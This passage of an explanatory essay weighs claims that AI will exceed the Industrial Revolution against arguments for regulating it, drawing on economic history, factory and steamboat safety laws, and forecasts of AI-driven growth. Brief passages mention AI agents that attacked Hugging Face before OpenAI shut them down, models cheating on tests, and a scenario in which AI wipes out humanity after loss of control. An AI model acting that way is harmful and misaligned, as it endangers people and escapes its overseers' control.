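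Even if a second Great Divergence is coming, how much it matters for regulation depends on how long the rules hold a country back. If two countries start out equal and one grows by 3% a year while the other grows by 1.5%, the first is about twice as rich after fifty years. A country that loses one year of growth, and then grows by 3% like its rival, stays about 3% poorer. The original divergence opened because many countries went without modern industry for a century or more. That history is a good argument against keeping AI out altogether, but a much weaker one against a slowdown of a year or two. The argument against a short slowdown would be stronger if small leads in AI tend to widen, as they might now that AI helps to build its successors.

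The report contains no estimate of the cost of safety rules for frontier models. The council predicts that deregulation will add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth for two decades, but that figure covers deregulation across the whole economy.

### The same comparison as a reason for caution

People who worry about AI make the size and speed claims too, often in stronger terms than Trump does. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told The Guardian in August 2025 that AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster. Taken literally, that is a hundred times as much change per year. In the same interview, he said he would have kept the technology in the laboratory for longer if the choice had been his. He had signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

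*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, opens by predicting that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. It has two endings. In one, American developers keep racing against China and their AI systems eventually wipe out humanity. In the other, they slow down long enough to make their systems safer, and humanity survives.

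*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and that this speed could itself be dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine everything invented since 1925 arriving within a decade. Technology would advance ten times faster, but presidents would still need to sleep and parliaments would still need to debate. The 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. They expect such a period to bring new weapons of mass destruction and new opportunities for dictators, as well as great benefits, and they want governments to prepare before it starts.

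### The comparison as a reason to expect slow change

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI could be very important but reject the claim about speed. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

They expect decades of delay because of the steps between an invention and its use. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slide presentation of the same work, illustrates these steps with one example. Researchers invent the language model, and a company uses it to build a product, such as a code editor. Some people start using the editor to make simple apps. Much later, people may come to expect programs made just for them. A better language model does not by itself shorten the later steps, because a hospital, for example, would still have to rewrite its procedures and retrain its staff.

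Narayanan and Kapoor also use the Industrial Revolution to predict what jobs people will do. As machines took over manual labour, many people moved into running and supervising the machines, and the two expect a growing share of future work to similarly consist of controlling AI.

Their view implies that existing institutions will mostly have time to adapt. A course page from Aalborg University says that Denmark can rely more on adjusting its existing rules if AI is normal, but may need entirely new institutions if AI is exceptional. Trump, by contrast, predicts a change larger than any in modern history but concludes that the government needs almost nothing new to deal with it.

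### What each side has to add

The size of a change is no argument for or against regulating it. A technology that could do enormous good may also be able to do enormous harm, and a rule that slows it down delays both.

To argue against regulation from the size of AI's effects, Trump and Vance also have to claim that regulation would forfeit a large part of the gains and that the dangers do not grow along with the benefits. People who want caution have to claim that the dangers grow with the power of the technology and that rules adopted in time could reduce them without destroying most of the benefit.

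The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman built a mathematical model of one version of this disagreement in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In the model, society gradually learns how dangerous a new technology is. If the possible damage is large and rises in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster growth makes it best to adopt the technology more slowly. If the damage is small, the usual conclusion holds, and a more productive technology is worth having sooner. The model does not determine which case describes AI, but it shows that "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" could be used to argue for either faster or slower adoption.

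Fast change can also be used to argue for either side. It leaves less time to notice mistakes, which favours making rules in advance, but it increases the output lost to delay. In an economy growing by 2% a year, a three-month delay leaves output about 0.5% lower than it would have been. At Hanson's 45% a year, the loss is about 9%.

### Whether AI can be both enormous and harmless

People in this debate disagree about how large AI's impact will be and how serious the catastrophic risk is. Four of their positions fit in a small table.

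| | Serious catastrophic risk | Small or negligible catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Large impact | Amodei | Trump; Narayanan and Kapoor (over decades) |
| Modest impact | | Acemoglu |

Amodei expects enormous benefits and also fears a loss of control. Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, supplied the lowest estimate in the Council of Economic Advisers' table, a gain of 0.9% to 1.6% over ten years. In a Project Syndicate article, *The AI Safety Debate Is All Wrong* (2024), he argued that fear of malevolent superintelligence distracts people from the harm that companies and governments can do with AI. He still wants regulation, mainly to protect workers and democracy, so someone can consider catastrophe unlikely and still support regulating AI.

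None of the four is in the remaining box, but the position makes sense. AI might become very good at breaking into computers or designing viruses and still do little for most businesses.

Trump says that AI will exceed the Industrial Revolution and that warnings of catastrophe are a hoax. These claims are hard to reconcile, though they do not contradict each other outright. A very important technology can be fairly safe. Vaccines, for example, changed the world without any danger of escaping human control. But to transform the economy within a few years, AI systems would probably have to do much of the work that people do now, including research, and companies would have to connect them to factories, banks and power grids. Those changes would go a long way towards creating a capable system and surroundings that allow it to act, which are two of the three conditions for loss of control that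 Yoshua Bengio described.

A simple inequality shows what follows:

chance of catastrophe ≥ chance that AI becomes that powerful × chance of catastrophe if it does

A person who doubts that AI will become very powerful can easily dismiss the warnings. Suppose she gives a 2% chance that AI becomes powerful enough to outdo the Industrial Revolution, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. The probability of catastrophe by that route is then 0.2%. For someone who is 90% sure that AI will become that powerful, and who accepts the same 10%, it is 9%. To get down to 0.2%, he has to believe that the chance of catastrophe from such powerful AI is only about one in 450. The numbers are invented, but the more confident Trump is about AI's power, the more confident he has to be that people can control it in order to dismiss the warnings.

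The claim that AI will have a large impact but pose negligible risk is therefore consistent only if one also assumes that very capable AI systems will be easy to control. The assumption must also cover the people who use them, since a perfectly obedient system could help a terrorist.

Narayanan and Kapoor supply a version of this premise, so they avoid Trump's difficulty even though they fall in the same category. They expect organisations to hand power to AI slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* describes superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They want society to prepare for catastrophic risks by becoming more resilient.

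Trump cannot simply borrow their answer, because he promises a fast change and has ordered government documents to call AI "super intelligence". Their answer also relies on people being free to impose limits on AI from outside the model. But Trump has claimed that any efforts to limit the technology are part of a conspiracy, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026).

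Trump could limit his argument to specialised tools that never do everything a person can, which is the kind of AI that the Council of Economic Advisers analysed. Such tools would be easier to control. But most of the council's estimates for them are smaller than its figure for computers and information technology, so he would have to give up much of the claim about how big AI will be.

There is some evidence that control is achievable. Developers have produced very capable models that rarely cheat on tests, and OpenAI shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face once it noticed them. But the argument needs control to be easy, and the Trump administration's own Action Plan says that the inner workings of frontier AI systems are "poorly understood", that their behaviour can be hard to predict, and that this makes them difficult to use where lives are at stake. The plan calls for a research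 programme on AI control under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon office that funds work on hard technical problems.

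## What happened to growth, wages and regulation in the Industrial Revolution

Historians usually date the Industrial Revolution from the 1760s to the 1830s, when British manufacturers moved cotton spinning into factories, learned to make better iron with coal and began to use steam power. Growth was slow, most workers waited decades for a large share of it, and Parliament began to regulate factories and railways while industry was still transforming the country. People who compare AI with the Industrial Revolution often imply instead that it was a sudden, unregulated boom that enriched everyone.

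### How slowly Britain grew

In 1962 the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per worker grew by about 1.3% a year between 1800 and 1830. Thirty years later Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley roughly halved that estimate, mainly by giving less weight to cotton, which had grown much faster than most industries. Robert Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009) uses their estimates, which put annual growth in output per worker at 0.26% from 1760 to 1800, 0.63% from 1800 to 1830 and 1.12% from 1830 to 1860. At those rates, output per worker would take about 270, 110 and 62 years to double.

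Stephen Broadberry and four colleagues later rebuilt the national accounts back to 1270 from farm records, customs ledgers and similar documents. The table shows their growth rates for output per head, which Broadberry (2022) reports in *British Economic Growth and Development*, and includes a post-war period for comparison.

| Period | Growth in output per head, per year | Years to double at that rate |
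|---|---|---|
| 1700 to the 1750s | 0.19% | 365 |
| 1750s to the 1800s | 0.44% | 158 |
| 1800s to the 1850s | 0.74% | 94 |
| 1950 to 1973 | 2.4% | 29 |

Output per head rose by about 80% in the century from the 1750s. It did not double until the early 1870s, after nearly 120 years.

Calling AI "bigger than the Industrial Revolution" is not a very ambitious claim about speed, because the growth rate rose only from 0.19% to 0.74% a year. If AI raised American growth from 2% to 2.5%, it would nearly match that acceleration, and incomes would double in 28 years instead of 35. The claim is extremely ambitious if it refers to size, because the growth that began in Britain continued and spread. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2016) found that trend growth per person was zero before the 1660s. Broadberry attributes Britain's rise to its economy shrinking less often and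 less severely than others did, so that it kept its gains.

Growth was slow partly because the famous inventions affected only a small part of the economy. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) reports that textiles, metals and machine-making together still employed only about 13% of British workers in 1851. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places. Steam made its largest contribution, about 0.4 points a year, between 1850 and 1870. On this evidence, an official who likens AI to the steam engine is comparing it to a technology that took most of a century to have its largest effect on productivity growth.

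Economic historians still disagree about the timing of productivity growth. Economics Observatory dates the take-off to about 1820, while *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) finds a gradual acceleration and no take-off.

Even slow growth was a great achievement when the population was rising so fast. Before industrialisation, the population could grow by just under 0.5% a year without wages falling. Between 1770 and 1820 it grew by 1.13% a year. Crafts calculates that such fast population growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier times, but they rose slightly.

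### Engels' pause

Allen found that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46%, but real wages (pay adjusted for the prices of what workers buy) rose by only 12%. He called this Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Over the following 60 years real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

Allen argues that the new machines raised the demand for capital. A growing industrial workforce needed factories, equipment, houses, streets and docks, and employers could not easily substitute extra workers for any of these. Because capital was scarce, the profit rate rose from around 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. The economy invested too little for wages to keep pace with output.

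The high profits eventually ended the pause, because in Allen's model workers save nothing and all investment comes from property owners:

investment as a share of national income = 0.138 × landowners' share + 0.196 × capitalists' share

On Allen's figures, landowners and capitalists each had about 22% of national income in 1770, which gives an investment rate of about 7%. By 1850 landowners had 10.5% and capitalists 42%, which gives a rate of nearly 10%. By then the stock of capital had caught up with the technology, and wages began to rise along with output. When Allen ran the model without population growth, the pause in wage growth largely disappeared, because the country had fewer extra workers to equip.

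Allen's headline figures need correcting. Crafts repeated the calculation and got a rise of 39% in output per worker instead of 46%. The 12% rise in wages comes from an index by Charles Feinstein, but Allen's own revision of that index gives 18%. The other main wage series show much larger rises.

| Measure | Rise from 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, as Crafts recalculated it | 39% |
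| Real wages: Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages: Allen's revision of Feinstein | 18% |
| Real wages: Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages: Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

If Clark is right, workers gained slightly more than their proportional share and there was no pause over the period as a whole. Allen objects that some of Clark's changes to the price index made it worse, and that wages stagnate for part of the period even in Clark's figures. Clark also estimates slower growth in national income than other researchers do. *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, 2020) calls Clark's income series unreliable as a guide to long-term growth because it assumes that people worked the same number of days every year. Most evidence suggests that the working year grew longer, in which case part of any rise in annual pay came from working more days.

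Crafts has a more serious objection, though he uses Allen's wage data. A worker cares how much bread and rent his wages will buy, while his employer cares how much cloth he has to sell to pay them. Cloth became much cheaper and food did not, so an employer could have to sell more cloth to pay a wage that bought little more bread. To measure labour's share of national income, one has to adjust wages and output by the same prices. Crafts did this and found that wages rose by about 44% between 1780 and 1840, slightly faster than output per worker, and that labour's share hardly changed. Capitalists' share of national income did rise, from 17% in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but they gained it from landowners.

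Both findings can be true. Ordinary people's living standards probably rose slowly for two generations, but the evidence that employers kept the workers' share of growth is much weaker than Allen's 46% and 12% suggest. Even in Clark's series, real wages grew by only about 0.6% a year. At that rate, an AI boom that matched the Industrial Revolution would not make voters noticeably richer within a presidential term.

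### The weavers, and what Acemoglu and Johnson conclude

Averages don't show what happened to particular trades. Around 1700 it took more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn, and by about 1795 machines had cut that to 300. Cheap yarn created a boom for people who wove it into cloth on handlooms at home. According to figures Crafts cites, their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805. Then factory owners adopted the power loom, and by 1830 handloom weavers' pay was back to 75 pence.

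In 1806 a handloom weaver earned about twice as much as a cotton factory worker, but by 1820 the weaver earned a quarter less than the factory worker, according to the MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026). Hundreds of thousands still stayed in the trade. Factories were hiring far too few people to employ them all, and many weavers disliked the long hours, close supervision and dangerous conditions there.

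Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, use the weavers to illustrate the argument of their book *Power and Progress* (2023). They reject the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that whatever makes an economy more productive will raise wages. The value of an additional worker determines what an employer will pay, and a machine can lower that value while raising output per worker. If a mill needs ten people to watch machines that do the work of a hundred, each of the ten is very productive, but the owner has no reason to hire an eleventh.

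Acemoglu and Johnson think workers share in the gains from new technology under two conditions. The technology has to create new tasks for people or enough extra demand in related trades, as mechanical spinning did for weavers, and workers need the power to claim a share. Before 1832 fewer than 10% of British men could vote, and until 1824 the law stopped workers from bargaining together. Acemoglu and Johnson think prosperity spread widely only after about 1850, when new kinds of work had become common. They want governments to steer AI towards creating new kinds of work too. Knowable Magazine describes their proposals as government intervention, bold new policies and retraining.

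The weavers' collapse is beyond dispute, but the general lesson is less certain. The timing of wage growth fits poorly with the claim about power. In Allen's figures, real wages grew by 0.86% a year between 1830 and 1860, yet most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, and trade unions lacked secure legal status until 1871. Wages therefore began to recover before workers had much formal power, as Allen's account of capital catching up would predict. There were also more new jobs than the weavers' story suggests. Crafts notes that lower-middle-class families, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, rose from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846.

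Allen's model implies that higher wages early on might have delayed the recovery by reducing the profits that paid for investment. But in his equation, capitalists invested only about a fifth of their profits, so moving a pound from profits to wages would have reduced investment by about a fifth of a pound. Britain could have done more for the weavers without giving up much growth, for instance by taxing the rich to support them.

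This history weakens the assumption that large gains from AI will reach most people without help. It has little bearing on Amodei's call for a slower pace, because neither outside evaluators nor a delay would determine who gets the money.

### The Luddites and the trades Britain refused to protect

The best historical support for the growth-first argument comes from the workers who tried to stop the machines. Between 1811 and 1816, textile workers known as Luddites broke into workshops in the Midlands and the north of England and smashed machines they blamed for low pay. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, and the authorities in York hanged 17 men in January 1813.

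Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, argues in *The Enlightened Economy* (2009) that Britain gained because its government sided with the innovators. Carl Benedikt Frey makes a similar case in *The Technology Trap* (2019). He argues that for centuries rulers blocked machines that replaced workers because they feared unrest. In the 1550s, for example, Parliament banned gig mills, machines for finishing woollen cloth. By the late eighteenth century Britain's rulers sided with the innovators, partly because merchants had gained power and partly because Britain was competing with other countries. Parliament repealed the ban on gig mills in 1809, although cloth workers had petitioned to have it enforced.

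After riots against spinning machines in 1779, Lancashire magistrates resolved that destroying the machines would only move them to another country, a version of today's argument about China. They were probably right. If Parliament had banned mechanical spinning to save the hand spinners' jobs, other countries would eventually have adopted it, and the weavers would have missed their boom.

This is strong evidence against banning a technology to protect the people it competes with. But Frey also regards the weavers' suffering as a warning for the age of AI. Parliament could have helped the weavers without banning machines, for example by passing the minimum wage that the House of Commons rejected in 1808.

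The state also intervened in industry. The cotton industry grew partly under the protection of restrictions on imported cloth, which Acemoglu and Johnson trace to lobbying by wool and silk producers. Until 1843, Britain banned the export of many textile machines to keep rivals from copying them, much as the United States now restricts exports of advanced chips. Foreigners obtained the machines anyway, often by smuggling them or hiring British mechanics.

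### The Locomotive Act of 1865

Opponents of regulation often cite the Locomotive Act of 1865, usually called the Red Flag Act. It limited self-propelled vehicles on British roads to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Each vehicle needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag to warn people with horses.

Parliament wrote the rule for steam traction engines, which weighed several tons, damaged roads and frightened horses. In 1878 it dropped the general requirement for a flag but kept the speed limits. Karl Benz patented a petrol car in Germany in 1886, and British law treated this much lighter machine as a traction engine. For the next ten years hardly anyone in Britain had a reason to buy or build one. In 1896 Parliament exempted light vehicles and let them travel at up to 14 miles an hour.

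The law almost certainly delayed British motoring, but how much it harmed the industry is less clear. Britain made fewer cars than France in 1913, which fits the usual story, but it made more than Germany, which had a ten-year start. High road tolls and competition from the railways had defeated an earlier generation of steam carriages in the 1830s, long before the law required a flag.

Even so, the Act is a fair warning to anyone drafting rules for AI. Frontier models change within months, so a law that defines a dangerous model by its size or cost could soon cover harmless ones. An expiry date would help, because legislators would have to review the law before renewing it. If the Act had included one, Parliament would have had to reconsider whether petrol cars needed a man walking in front of them.

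### Safety laws during the boom

Parliament passed laws to protect child workers in cotton mills in 1802 and 1819, but it left enforcement largely to local magistrates, who did little. The Factory Act of 1833 was the first to work reasonably well. It banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited those aged nine to twelve to nine hours a day. It also provided for four inspectors, who could enter any mill the law covered. Four people could not watch several thousand mills, and many parents and owners lied about children's ages, which were hard to check because England did not begin registering births nationally until 1837. Still, the share of children under 13 in the cotton workforce fell by more than half within a few years, according to figures the economist Clark Nardinelli compiled in 1980. He thought that better machines and rising incomes would have reduced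 child labour in any case, though more slowly.

Some economists predicted that limiting working hours would ruin industry. In 1837 Nassau Senior, one of the best known in Britain, argued that a cotton mill made its entire net profit in the last hour of the working day, so shortening the day by an hour would wipe it out. Ten years later Parliament limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours a day, and the industry survived. British mills used about 250 million pounds of raw cotton in 1830 and more than a billion in 1860. They might have used even more without the laws, but the ruin Senior predicted did not happen.

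Railways faced a stricter check from 1842, when the government gained the power to postpone the opening of a passenger line if its inspectors thought the line unsafe. AI companies would face similar precautionary regulation if they had to pass a test before releasing a model. The railway rule did not discourage investors, who put large sums into railways in the mid-1840s, though many of them lost their money.

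The Alkali Act of 1863 regulated chemical works that made soda for soap, glass and textiles. The works gave off hydrogen chloride, an acidic gas that killed trees and crops for miles around. The Act required them to capture at least 95% of it, and within about a year the chief inspector, Robert Angus Smith, reported that they were capturing over 98%. Compliance was fairly cheap because the chemist William Gossage had invented a way in 1836 to wash the gas out with water. Manufacturers could also use the captured acid to make bleach. Before the law, most had little reason to capture the gas, because a farmer with dead crops could rarely prove which factory had killed them.

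A federal report counted 233 explosions on American steamboats between 1816 and 1848, which killed about 2,560 people and injured about 2,100. Congress passed a safety law in 1838, but explosions continued. The law gave inspectors no precise standard for a safe boiler and relied heavily on punishment instead, allowing courts to treat an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence.

In 1852 Congress required inspectors to test each steamboat boiler at one and a half times its working pressure, required pilots and engineers to have licences, and appointed supervising inspectors to enforce the rules. Deaths in steamboat accidents fell by roughly two-thirds over the next decade. The inspectors probably deserve much of the credit, as the historian John Burke argued in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966). Even so, the boilers of the overloaded steamboat *Sultana* exploded in 1865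 and more than 1,100 people died.

The two steamboat laws help test the argument that governments can rely on courts to punish harm afterwards. Steamboat owners already had good reasons to avoid explosions, since they could lose the boat, their customers and a lawsuit, but these reasons were not enough. Clear standards and inspections before each boat sailed the following season did more to prevent explosions, and they did not cause the steamboat business to collapse.

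None of this proves that regulation helped growth. British output per worker grew faster after 1830, when most of these safety laws began, but railways and better steam engines are a more likely reason. Nobody can compare Britain with an otherwise identical country that had no inspectors, or with one that had them in 1780.

The history is least helpful on catastrophic risk. Most of these laws came after years of visible harm that the country could survive. Congress could pass a weak law in 1838, see that people were still dying, and pass a better one in 1852. If people lost control of a very capable AI system, they might not have 14 years to replace a weak law, or be able to enforce a better one.

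## How much growth economists expect from AI

The growth-first argument depends on AI's economic gains being very large, but economists' estimates of those gains differ by a factor of more than a hundred. In the lowest estimate, AI adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth. In the highest, the economy grows by 20% a year or more and doubles in under four years. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how many tasks AI can do, whether it can do research, and how much the tasks it can't do will slow the rest of the economy.

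### Total factor productivity

An economy can grow by using more workers and machines, or by getting more out of the ones it has. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, measures the second kind of growth. If a bakery with the same staff and ovens as last year bakes 3% more bread because it schedules orders better, its TFP has risen by 3%. If it had bought another oven instead, economists would credit much of the extra bread to capital.

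Labour productivity is output per hour of work. It rises when TFP rises or when workers get more equipment. GDP also grows when people work more hours. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, American GDP has grown by about 3% a year since 1947 and productivity by about 2%. A forecast of TFP growth is therefore usually lower than a forecast of GDP growth, even when two economists expect the same thing from AI.

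### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu's low forecast comes from a paper he circulated in 2024 and published the next year, Acemoglu (2025), *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It relies on Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978. If trucking accounts for 3% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, the theorem says that the whole economy gains about 0.3%. Acemoglu applied the same reasoning to AI:

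TFP gain over ten years = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

= 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

That is about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu began with an estimate that AI could speed up tasks worth 19.9% of GDP, and assumed that businesses would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of them, or 4.6% of GDP. He based the cost saving on two experiments in which AI cut the labour cost of a task by an average of about 27%. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of such tasks, so the overall saving is 14.4%.

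He then argued that 0.66% was probably too high. The experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and check, such as answering customers' routine questions, and AI would do less well where success is harder to define. Allowing for that, he lowered his estimate to about 0.53%. The Council of Economic Advisers took its GDP forecast of 0.9% to 1.6% from him, and that figure is higher because it includes the extra investment that AI would encourage.

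The 23% is the weakest input. It comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) and describes what was profitable at the time. Using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will not become cheaper to use in those years.

### A tenfold difference from the same formula

In *AI and Growth* (2024), Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with different numbers. Philippe Aghion shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for his work on how innovation drives growth.

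| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI would pay | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | about 53% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The biggest difference is in the first row. Changing only that number would raise Acemoglu's result from 0.66% to about 2%. Changing only the share of tasks where AI pays would raise it to 1.4%, and changing only the labour saving to about 1%. Because the effects multiply, making all three changes gives a result ten times as large.

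Aghion and Bunel have a good reason for changing the second row, because the cost of computing had been falling by about 22% a year. At that rate, AI would be cost-effective in roughly half of the suitable tasks within a decade. Their 40% saving is more debatable because it includes an experiment with programmers that Acemoglu left out as too narrow.

The 60% is the least reliable of their numbers. It comes from a study of which human abilities AI might affect, and a job can depend on those abilities without AI making it much cheaper. The study also counted tasks rather than their share of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel had to assume that the two were about the same. They acknowledge how much their estimate depends on such choices. The formula gives 0.07 points a year with the lowest inputs they found in the literature and 1.24 with the highest.

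The formula can produce still larger numbers. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments on consultants, data analysts and managers, in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time a task took by a further 8%. Projecting this forward, the paper puts the average productivity boost over the decade at 175% and multiplies:

19.9% × 175.1% × 57% = about 20%

That would be close to two points a year. But the formula uses a cost saving, and no cost can fall by 175%. A worker who gets 2.75 times as much done needs 64% less time for each task, and putting 64% into the formula gives a gain of about 7%, close to Aghion and Bunel's. The calculation also assumes that businesses will use AI wherever they can, whether or not it is profitable.

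Aghion and Bunel checked their result against history. Annual productivity growth in Europe rose by 1.3 percentage points when factories reorganised around electricity in the 1920s. In the United States it rose by 0.8 points during the computer and internet boom that began in the mid-1990s. If AI does as well, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 points to annual productivity growth for a decade. This approach avoids guessing about tasks, but it assumes that AI is comparable to electricity and computers, and a sceptic would want evidence of that.

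In both earlier cases the boost faded. After 2007, American productivity growth fell to 1% a year, lower than before the boom. Aghion and Bunel expect AI's boost to fade too once businesses have finished adopting it, unless AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas.

### How the 2024 estimates have aged

The experiments behind these estimates tested AI tools from 2023 or earlier, which mostly answered questions or suggested text. By July 2026 OpenAI's agents were working for days without supervision, so estimates of what AI can do and how much time it saves are probably out of date. The high forecasts could still be wrong, because the newer systems add to growth only if businesses use them.

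Acemoglu kept the 0.66% estimate when he published the paper in 2025. Aghion and Bunel repeated their estimate of 0.8 to 1.3 points in *Ignore the doomsayers*, a later article with a colleague. Other economists' estimates mostly fall between these two. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) used Acemoglu's framework with newer data and a wider range of occupations, and estimated that AI would raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) expected AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and Britain, and less in countries with smaller finance and technology industries. Jonathan Haskel, a former member of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, and his co-authors estimated a gain of up to one point in the United States but only about 0.3 in Europe, according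 to MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute that hosted him.

A few forecasts are higher. Cunningham (2025) converted a range of forecasts to a common annual scale and lists an estimate of 2.5 points a year from economists at the Bank for International Settlements.

The most important criticism of Acemoglu, made in *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, is that he set out to assess AI's effect on the whole economy but left out the most important ways it could work, above all by speeding up research. The essay argues that if laboratories came to rely more on computing, that alone could double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that their estimates leave out research too. All the estimates so far therefore cover only what happens if AI makes existing work cheaper.

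### When AI does the research

The case for much faster growth is that AI could remove the limit set by the number of workers, which is hard to increase. If a country doubles its machines but not its workers, output less than doubles, because many of the new machines have nobody to run them. If AI could do all the work, a country could build more workers as well as more machines. Doubling the computers and robots would double output, which would pay for more of them. Some of the AI workers would also do research, so the machines would keep improving as their number grew.

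Epoch AI built a model of this loop and described it in *GATE* (2025). It has three parts:

1. Investment buys chips and research, which increase the amount of effective computing power, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.
2. More effective computing power lets AI do a larger share of the tasks that people now do, and lets more copies of it work on each one.
3. The extra work raises output, and society invests part of that output in more AI.

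GATE limits growth in some ways. Building chip factories too quickly is expensive, energy runs short, and users can add a resource in fixed supply, such as land. But the model also makes some generous assumptions. A single planner decides how much to invest and, in the basic version, knows exactly what AI will be able to do. Real investors don't know that and would probably spend less. The list of tasks never changes, and the model leaves out any shortage of training data. It also leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI, an omission that would make its growth estimates too low. Epoch AI presents GATE as a way to explore assumptions, so a run that ends in enormous growth shows what those assumptions imply and is not a forecast.

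In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examine a dozen arguments for and against explosive growth, which they define as 20% to 30% a year, about ten times the normal rate in rich countries today. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at about even. They complain that many objections lack numbers. Land and energy are limited, for example, but few critics have worked out whether those limits would stop growth at 5% or at 50%. They also warn against putting too much trust in their estimate, because it applies economic models to conditions that nobody has observed.

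### The slowest essential task

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, makes the main reply. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains that he thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era but still expects modest growth for a decade or two. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and the arrival of electricity, antibiotics, aircraft and the internet in that time didn't change the long-run rate. A desktop computer today is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

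Jones argues that growth from AI is limited by weak links, the tasks that hold back output even when other tasks improve. If a restaurant gets an AI system that takes orders and does the accounts instantly and for free, its kitchen can still cook only 100 meals a night. The kitchen limits the business more as AI gets better at its own tasks.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a formula. Suppose AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that now account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes:

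output afterwards ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

σ measures how easily the economy can make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. If σ is zero, no such substitution is possible, and free software would bring no gain. As σ approaches one, the gain from free software grows without limit. Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3.

| Tasks that AI makes free | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
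|---|---|---|---|
| All software (2% of GDP) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All work a person could do at a computer (a third of GDP) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

A gain of 19% is small for a machine that does all of a country's desk work perfectly. Spread over 20 years, it would add about 0.9 points a year, within the range that Aghion and Bunel took from history. The estimate depends heavily on σ and on the assumption that nothing else changes. The calculation assumes that accountants and programmers who lose their jobs produce nothing afterward. If some of them became nurses or electricians, they would strengthen the weak links and output would rise further.

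Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with AI helping to produce new ideas. In one version, machines keep improving relative to people at the pace seen in the American private sector since 1950. Growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are only 13% richer than they would have been without the acceleration. In the other, all machines improve as fast as computers have. Growth passes 6% in 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means only that the model predicts runaway growth and then stops being useful.

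The faster version has the economy growing at 4.2% a year from the start of the simulation in 2020, about twice the actual rate. The evidence for the slower version is fragile too. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated since 1950, a method they call a "heroic measurement". If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

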